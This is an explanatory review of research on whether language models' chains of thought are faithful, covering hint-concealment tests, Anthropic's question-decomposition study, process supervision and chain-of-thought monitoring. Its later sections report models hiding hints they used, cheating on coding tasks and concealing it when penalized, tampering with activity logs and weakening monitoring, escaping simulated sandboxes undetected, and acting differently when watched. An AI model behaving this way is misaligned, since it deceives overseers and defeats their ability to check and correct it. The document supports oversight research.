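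That count relies on a lenient definition, which METR calls relaxed faithfulness. A trace passes if it acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in working it out. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace passes because it shows the arithmetic, although the story about the dream is false. When METR required models to admit using the clue, they did so unreliably, even when the clues were complex. METR also wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. This prompt may have encouraged the models to mention the clues.

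*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) measured how much the probability of an answer changed after an intervention on the chain of thought, and found that four models depended more on their chains in languages with fewer resources, such as training text. A question that a model can answer from memory in English may require written reasoning in a language it knows less well.

But models also write out more than they have to. Dhoot and colleagues tried five kinds of complex hint, some of which a model could decode silently. Even for those, every model followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. They suspect that models learn this habit in training, and their comparison of successive versions of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that training can change it.

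After fine-tuning on examples, OLMo followed simple hints in 19% of runs and concealed the hint in 43% of those runs. It often described the conflict in its chain of thought, for example that the calculation gave C but the tag gave B, and then chose B. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed hints in 15% of runs but concealed 57% of the hints it followed. It now tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer, then present that answer as its own. A final stage of reinforcement learning cut the share of hints it followed to 10% but did not significantly change how often it concealed them.

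## Whether separate contexts for subquestions make reasoning more faithful

When a model writes a whole chain of thought in one context, the question, the options and any hint can influence every step, so any step can be biased toward an answer the model is already likely to give. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), tested whether a model reasons more faithfully when it answers subquestions in separate contexts. They released it alongside the paper by Lanham and colleagues and reused two of that paper's tests.

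### Scooby-Doo and the kangaroo's pouch

Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked a model, among other questions, whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, yes or no. With a plain chain of thought, the model wrote in a single call that Scooby is about the size of a Great Dane and might weigh 150 pounds, that a pouch is like a small pillowcase, and that he is far too big. When then prompted for its answer, the model chose no.

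In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model still works in one context but writes its reasoning as subquestions and answers. To decide whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo pouch, a model asked what kind of animal he is (a Great Dane), how big Great Danes are (32 to 36 inches tall at the shoulder) and how big a pouch is (about 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide). It then answered no.

Factored decomposition uses similar subquestions but answers each one in a fresh context. One model call receives the question and the options and lists subquestions, leaving placeholders where one depends on the answer to another. A program sends each subquestion that has no unfilled placeholders to a separate call, then returns the answers to the first call, which fills in placeholders and revises its list. A call may therefore receive only "How big is an average Great Dane?", without the cartoon or the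 kangaroo from the original question. A final call receives the original question, the options and all the subquestions with their answers, and picks an option.

Both decomposed traces leave out the plain chain's step that a dog 32 inches tall is too big for a pouch 12 inches deep, so the model makes that comparison without writing it down when it chooses an answer.

### Why a fresh context should help

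Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is yes. A model writing one long chain has that opinion in its context when it estimates the size of the pouch, and it may pick a generous figure to match. A separate call that receives only the question about the pouch can't adjust its estimate to fit the user's opinion. The inference call in selection-inference is similarly limited to the input it receives.

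Radhakrishnan and colleagues also expected the model to ignore its reasoning less often. In one of their examples, the model first finds out which basketball player holds the scoring record and then asks, "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" The second subquestion contains the first answer, so the model can't easily ignore that answer.

### Accuracy and three measures of faithfulness

The researchers tested an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, using 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require combining facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA has questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. All the prompts used the same 14 example questions, which the researchers had first chosen for factored decomposition.

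| Measure, averaged over the four sets | Examples without reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | not applicable | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | not applicable | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the prompt was biased | 10.5 points | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

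The sensitivity score is roughly the percentage of answers that changed, as in Lanham and colleagues' version of the test. In the last row, a smaller loss counts as a sign of more faithful reasoning, because in the reasoning the team read, the model never mentioned the bias.

Factored decomposition did best on all three measures of faithfulness, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of plain chain-of-thought prompting, a difference of about 50 of the 1,200 questions. It kept only a third of the accuracy gain that chains of thought brought over examples without reasoning. On OpenBookQA it scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for examples without reasoning. Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense on their own. The model sometimes repeated such a question unchanged after failing to get an answer.

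The 0.4-point difference between the two single-context methods amounts to about five questions, so chain-of-thought decomposition lost almost no accuracy. Whether it was more faithful than a plain chain of thought depends on the measure, because it was far more sensitive to added mistakes, but bias reduced its accuracy more.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the results, but gave no formula for the rescaling. If the worst of the three methods gets 0 on each measure and the best gets 1, the averages are 0.13 for a plain chain, 0.30 for chain-of-thought decomposition and 1 for factored decomposition. On such a scale, a score of 1 means only that a method beat the other two on every measure.

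The ranking of the two single-context methods also depends on the weights. Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes to it both test whether the model ignores its reasoning. If these two tests together counted as much as the bias test, the two methods would score 0.19 and 0.22, almost a tie. Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose equal weights because they had no view on which measure mattered most.

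The bias row is itself an average of two tests with very different results. In one, the right answer in every example was (A), the pattern that Turpin and colleagues had used. The three methods barely differed, and factored decomposition even gained 2.1 points, which the team put down to noise. In the other test, the user suggested a wrong answer:

| Method | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
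|---|---|
| Examples without reasoning | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 9.2 points |

This is the clearest evidence for separate contexts. Answering subquestions in a single context did not protect the model from the suggestion, but answering them separately cut the loss by about two thirds. The remaining loss of 9.2 points means the suggestion still affected many answers.

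### How the bias can get back in

The call that writes the subquestions sees the whole prompt, including any suggestion from the user, and its wording can pass on a bias. For example, one TruthfulQA question asks when you should watch out for vampires, and the right answer is that they aren't real. The model used the phrase "according to common folklore and mythology" in four subquestions. The answers were that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night, that the phase of the moon affects them and, finally, that the time to watch out is a new moon. The last call then chose "in dark places", which none of the answers had mentioned.

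A reader can at least see this framing, but can't see which subquestions the model chose not to ask. Selection-inference has the same weakness in how it chooses facts.

The fresh context may also contain more than intended. The prompt told the model to make every subquestion self-contained and to quote passages from the question in full, which could carry a misleading passage along. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and the only subquestion repeats it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gave models a tool for delegating parts of a long document to other calls, and found that two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, sometimes passed on the exact original question. Splitting the work achieves little in such cases, though it could still remove a user's suggested answer if the first call doesn't copy it.

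The final call can also ignore the answers to the subquestions, as in least-to-most prompting. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged this but expected it to have a smaller effect than biased reasoning would.

In factored decomposition, the final prompt described the subquestion answers as carefully selected for correctness and included an instruction to "defer to them on all matters". In the other two methods, the model was only asked for the most likely answer based on the reasoning. Some of the extra sensitivity to missing or wrong steps may therefore come from this instruction rather than the separate contexts. Giving all three methods the same instruction would have tested this.

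The added mistakes also differed: for a plain chain, the team had a model alter one sentence, while for the decomposed methods it put a wrong answer after a subquestion. A wrong answer is more likely to matter than a change to an incidental sentence. When the team changed the answer about whether spiders eat eggplant pests to "no", the model switched to saying that spiders can't help eggplant farmers. This difference may explain part of the jump from 9.6% to 28.7%, which is between two methods that both use a single context.

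A smaller effect of bias doesn't always mean more faithful reasoning. The team also asked the model for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user had described their own views. Only 4.7% of answers disagreed with the user after a plain chain, compared with 14.7% after factored decomposition. A model unaffected by the user's views would disagree about half the time. But the model openly discussed those views in its plain chains, so their influence was visible. With factored decomposition, it probably failed to write subquestions that conveyed the user's views. The team did not count this result as a gain in faithfulness.

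### Later evidence

There seem to be no direct replications on newer models. Young and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) list answering subquestions as one way to improve faithfulness, but the closest later experiments measure something else or keep everything in one context.

The cost in accuracy does have a good later test. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* gave nine models the same subquestions in two ways, either all in one prompt or one at a time without the original question. People had checked every list of subquestions, so bad splits can't explain the results. These are the average changes in accuracy over six sets of questions, compared with asking directly:

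| Model | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.0 points | −3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.6 points | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |

The two strongest models scored nearly 4 points lower with separate contexts than with a single context, about the same as the 3.8-point gap in 2023. The single-context prompt also contained worked examples, which may account for some of the difference. The study did not measure faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether separate contexts made these models' reasoning more faithful.

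It did find that a model's direct answer is more likely to be wrong if it disagrees with the answer the model reaches through subquestions. In 17 of 18 comparisons, declining to answer when the two disagreed caught errors better than asking the model whether it was sure. This check works even if neither answer comes with a faithful trace, but it misses errors that appear in both answers.

Evidence for separating contexts also comes from fact-checking. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a model drafts a response, writes questions to check the draft, and answers them. The model did better when it answered the questions without seeing the draft, since it could no longer repeat the draft's mistakes. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach to disputes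 in which the user asks the model to side with "me" or "them". It compares the model's choices with those it makes when letters replace the two parties, so that the model can't tell which one is the user.

Adding structure within a single context has had worse results. *TRUE* (2026) compared ordinary chains of thought with Plan-and-Solve prompting, in which the model writes a plan before carrying it out. The two were about equally accurate on a set of hard reasoning tasks (71.5% and 70.0%). But when the researchers executed the written steps blind, 54.3% of the apparently correct Plan-and-Solve solutions failed, compared with 4.2% of the ordinary chains.

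*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 examples of classifying texts as positive or negative. Asking the model to explain why each step was necessary produced more steps, but the answers depended on them only slightly more (15.4% against 14.1%). Asking it to go through the signs of sentiment one by one raised the dependence from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The gain in dependence is small for a sample of 100, since dependence under the ordinary prompts already differed by 2.2 points between the two comparisons.

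That fall in accuracy resembles the trade-off from 2023, and *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work that points to the same tension. But accuracy and faithfulness need not conflict on every question, since accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning, according to *RFEval* (2026).

Question difficulty probably matters too. In the 2023 experiment, the model already got about 80% of questions right without any reasoning, so it often had little need for its subquestions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed one step in a chain, had the model continue from there, and found that answers depended more on the steps as tasks became harder for the model. The paper also criticizes tests that ask for the final answer in a separate turn, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did, because the model can then work out the answer again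 from the original question. Nobody appears to have tested whether separate contexts have a larger or smaller advantage on harder problems.

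## Reasoning traces as a means of oversight

The experiments with separate contexts measured how much an answer depended on the written steps. A more practical use of those steps is to help a person supervising an AI system notice when it is about to do something it shouldn't. Three proposals for supervising models in this way appeared between November 2021 and August 2022, when chain-of-thought prompting was new.

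### Thinking in view

The earliest work on reasoning traces as a means of oversight came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Its Visible Thoughts Project (MIRI, 2021) offered $1.2 million in prizes for transcripts of text adventure games that included the writer's thoughts while making up the story. Each transcript would have about 1,000 steps, with some 250 words of thoughts for every 50 words of story. Writing a hundred of them would take one author roughly 20 years.

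In the sample transcript, the player is a new student at a magical academy and hears a shout. From the story, the player learns only that it sounded like Morven, a first-year fire mage. Anyone who reads the thoughts also learns that Morven has just found a zombie and will attack it with fire, out of the player's sight, and can guess what is coming.

MIRI planned to train one part of a model to write the thoughts and another to write the story from them. It hoped that an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict the next turn of the story, and that changing a thought would change the story in a controllable way. Researchers later tested the second idea on chains of thought by cutting and altering them. Nate Soares, who wrote the project's announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that rely on readable thoughts, but wanted evidence on how far modern systems could think that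 way. The project closed in May 2024.

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued more broadly that people can trust a system either because it has scored well on similar tasks or because they understand what each part does and why the parts together should give a good answer. Someone who wonders whether iron supplements will help them can't easily measure the outcome in advance, so they need a review of the evidence that follows a sound method. The same is true of most long-term questions in research and policy.

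Stuhlmüller and Byun's safety argument was that a system trained only on a score will, once it is capable enough, raise the score in whatever way is easiest, which could include tampering with the sensors behind it. If people instead approve each part because it does a sensible job, training does not reward tampering. They admitted that training a whole system on its final score almost always improves the score, and that the names of the parts then stop describing what they do. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has a part called a world model, but DeepMind trained all the parts together to win, so that part need not represent the game in a form a person could follow. One reader replied that anyone running such a system would face strong pressure to train on the final score anyway. Developers of reasoning models have largely done so.

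In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, later the lead author of the Anthropic tests that cut and altered chains, proposed externalized reasoning oversight. A model would reason in text, and other models would read the text and catch unacceptable reasoning before it led to harm. She wanted the monitoring models to vary, with some smaller and some trained or prompted differently, but conceded that they might still all cooperate to cause harm.

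MIRI wanted a reasoning trace to predict the output, Ought wanted every step to make sense by itself, and Lanham wanted the trace to expose bad intentions. All three assumed that the reasoning that matters appears in the text, that the text is truthful, and that training does not degrade it.

### Rewarding steps or answers

Process supervision turns Ought's preference into a training method. Someone judges each step a model writes, and those judgments train the model or a second model that checks its work. In outcome supervision, the training signal depends only on the final answer.

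In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using GSM8K word problems. They measured the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, or trace error. Models trained on outcomes got about as many answers right as models trained on steps, and they needed much less labeling. But getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps or a learned approximation of it. The best results cut wrong answers from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%.

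Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when the result can be checked reliably and completely, and process feedback in most other cases. Supervising a model by reading its work falls mostly in the second group, since people read the work because they can't fully check the result.

At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that step labels also improved accuracy on harder problems. A model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, and a verifier picked one. They trained one verifier on whether the final answer was right. For the other, people labeled about 800,000 individual steps, and the verifier learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. Its score for a whole solution was the product of those probabilities:

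$$\text{score}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{step } i \text{ is correct})$$

The verifier trained on steps scores a solution by multiplying its step ratings, so a solution with steps rated 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 scores 0.39, however plausible its answer looks. On 500 test problems, this verifier picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained on outcomes and 69.6% for a majority vote. The survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes the improvement over the outcome-trained verifier as about 8%, which is a relative gain. The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, but step labels still did better in a smaller experiment where both learned from the same ones.

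These verifiers only chose among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on their verdicts, so it had no incentive to make a bad step look good. Developers create that incentive when they use the verdicts as rewards. Verifiers have biases, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a verifier's scores can learn to exploit those biases without reasoning any better.

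Labeling steps is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper sources of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several, including Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step several times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step might get 0.75. This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't directly measure whether the step is correct, so a faulty step rates highly if the model usually recovers from it. *LeanPRM* instead takes labels from Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

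Process supervision also conflicts with reading traces for signs of misconduct. A model rewarded for steps that look good will learn to write steps that look good, and a reader then learns less from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends protecting the readability of chains of thought, but acknowledges that process supervision may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes them harder to monitor.

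### What a monitor needs

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Emmons and colleagues use a narrower definition for chains of thought, calling a chain monitorable if a reader can use it to determine whether the model is taking bad actions.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent decides to edit the test that detects the bug. Its trace might give a false reason for opening the file and omit most of the agent's reasoning, but still mention the plan to edit the test. A monitor could catch the plan from that mention alone, even though the trace is unfaithful. A faithful trace can also be useless to a monitor that can't follow it. Because monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the trace, a poor result may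 be due to a weak monitor.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker's team at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model that was learning to write code and sometimes cheated on its tasks. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The reasoning model often stated that it meant to cheat. A reasoning trace can therefore be very useful for monitoring even if it fails a strict test of faithfulness. The hint experiments, which look for one omitted influence, do not measure this usefulness.

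OpenAI followed this up in December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* again reports that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and combined two measures of its success:

$$\text{score}=\text{share of bad runs flagged}\times\text{share of good runs cleared}$$

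A monitor that flags 95% of the bad runs and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.855, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears no good ones. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor.

The score doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be real when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 runs in a million involve misconduct, and a monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms along with 95 real ones, and usually another model will have to sort through them. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, quotes a researcher who analyzed an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. The researcher concluded that agents produce so much activity that people can't realistically monitor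 them without more AI. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced agent review the actions and reasoning of another.

### When training touches the text

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organizations published a joint position on monitoring reasoning traces. They called it a promising opportunity but said that, like every other known method of oversight, it lets some misbehavior through. They also thought the opportunity might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it.

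Baker's team showed that developers can lose this means of oversight by penalizing a model for writing about cheating. The model stopped writing about cheating but kept doing it at a high rate. OpenAI concluded that developers should avoid training chains of thought to look well behaved, even though the text may then contain things a company would rather not show users.

Grading chains of thought does not always do this much damage. OpenAI found in 2026 that it had accidentally graded them in some training runs, including for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it had already released. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer, in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying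 those models that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining 20% seems reasonable, since a model that had learned to keep something out of its reasoning might also look normal in such an analysis. The accidental grading may have done less harm than the penalty in Baker's experiment because it was weaker or aimed at something other than misbehavior.

Training can also make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing chains that carry information about its own output. The quantity is mutual information, which measures how much reading the chain *C* reduces uncertainty about the output *O*:

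$$I(C;O)=H(O)-H(O\mid C)$$

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, *H*(*O*) is 1 bit for a reader who only wants to know which it will do. A chain of thought provides the full bit if it determines the outcome, and no information if it is equally compatible with both outcomes.

The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose chains had become less informative. Training had compressed the first model's chains, the second had learned to get past a monitor, and the third had been affected by documents in its training data. Monitorability improved in all three. The training also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses from models whose chains had not been degraded. A high reward doesn't guarantee an honest account of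 motives, since a chain that simply announced the output in advance would also carry a lot of information about it.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can also make reasoning easier to monitor, even when that isn't the goal. The worst results came from penalizing a model for what it wrote about its own misconduct, which directly rewards it for not mentioning the misconduct.

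### Control over what gets written

A model can only keep something out of its reasoning if it has some control over what it writes there. In March 2026 OpenAI tested this by instructing models to make specific changes to their chains of thought. The models did surprisingly badly, which OpenAI took as good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it. In two families of open-weight models, the larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning.

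The November study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, and training on text generated by other models, can increase this control. This is hard to reconcile with the March result, in which later training seemed to reduce control, because reinforcement learning is a large part of that training. The kind of training may matter more than the amount. OpenAI calls control and the ability to reason without written steps imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from the two together that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

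Tests by the UK AI Security Institute also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, according to 凤凰网科技, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figure for how often models leave out content without being told to, which matters more for oversight.

The institute also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The rate was 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not identify. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. The version tested was a pre-release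 one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The monitor had no traces to read, so this result doesn't show that monitoring fails in general, though it is often quoted that way. It is better evidence of how much an overseer would lose if traces stopped being informative, because the remaining method, watching actions, is getting weaker too.

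Models also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor. A test trace that shows no problems is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than it would be if the model couldn't tell tests from ordinary use.

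Google DeepMind concedes that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models. Mills adds that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often, and that the company did not intend this. OpenAI also disputes the press report that a new technique behind the model may have made its thinking less transparent.

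Astra's traces were still useful. Some of its agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work. According to 凤凰网科技, the reasoning in those cases remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that models had successfully tampered with it.

### Evidence or guarantee

Korbak and colleagues want developers to use monitoring alongside other safety methods and to study what makes it work. The UK AI Security Institute considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. METR's experiment with clues supports that view, since models almost never hid a clue that they had to reason about. Reading traces has little downside for an overseer while the traces are still informative.

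Skeptics mostly object to how much depends on chain-of-thought monitoring. In one study, OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use, but expects its models to become harder to monitor in this way. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup, although it is investing in other methods, and that within a year chains of thought will very likely be unable to serve their current purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts will keep getting harder.

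Much of the disagreement is about whether an overseer is relying on what a trace reveals or on the absence of anything suspicious. A trace that states a plan to cheat is strong evidence whether or not other traces are honest. A safety case usually depends on the absence of such statements, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often traces reveal misconduct when it occurs. Suppose 1% of runs involve misconduct and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If traces reveal misconduct 95% of the time, a clean trace lowers the probability of misconduct from 1% to about 0.05%. If they reveal it half the time, a clean trace lowers it only to about 0.5%. Developers can't measure this rate directly because they don't see the misconduct that models hide successfully, so they have to estimate it from planted cases and from the incidents they happen to find.

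Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warned in May that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without action, in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report that drew on 25 expert interviews. By December the institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. Some researchers have argued for keeping all of a model's reasoning in text, and even for banning architectures that can think at length without writing. Others reply that a network always does some of its computation internally, and would rather develop tools for reading its internal states. draganover asks only that every leading developer publish, as OpenAI has done, how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as their text prediction improves.
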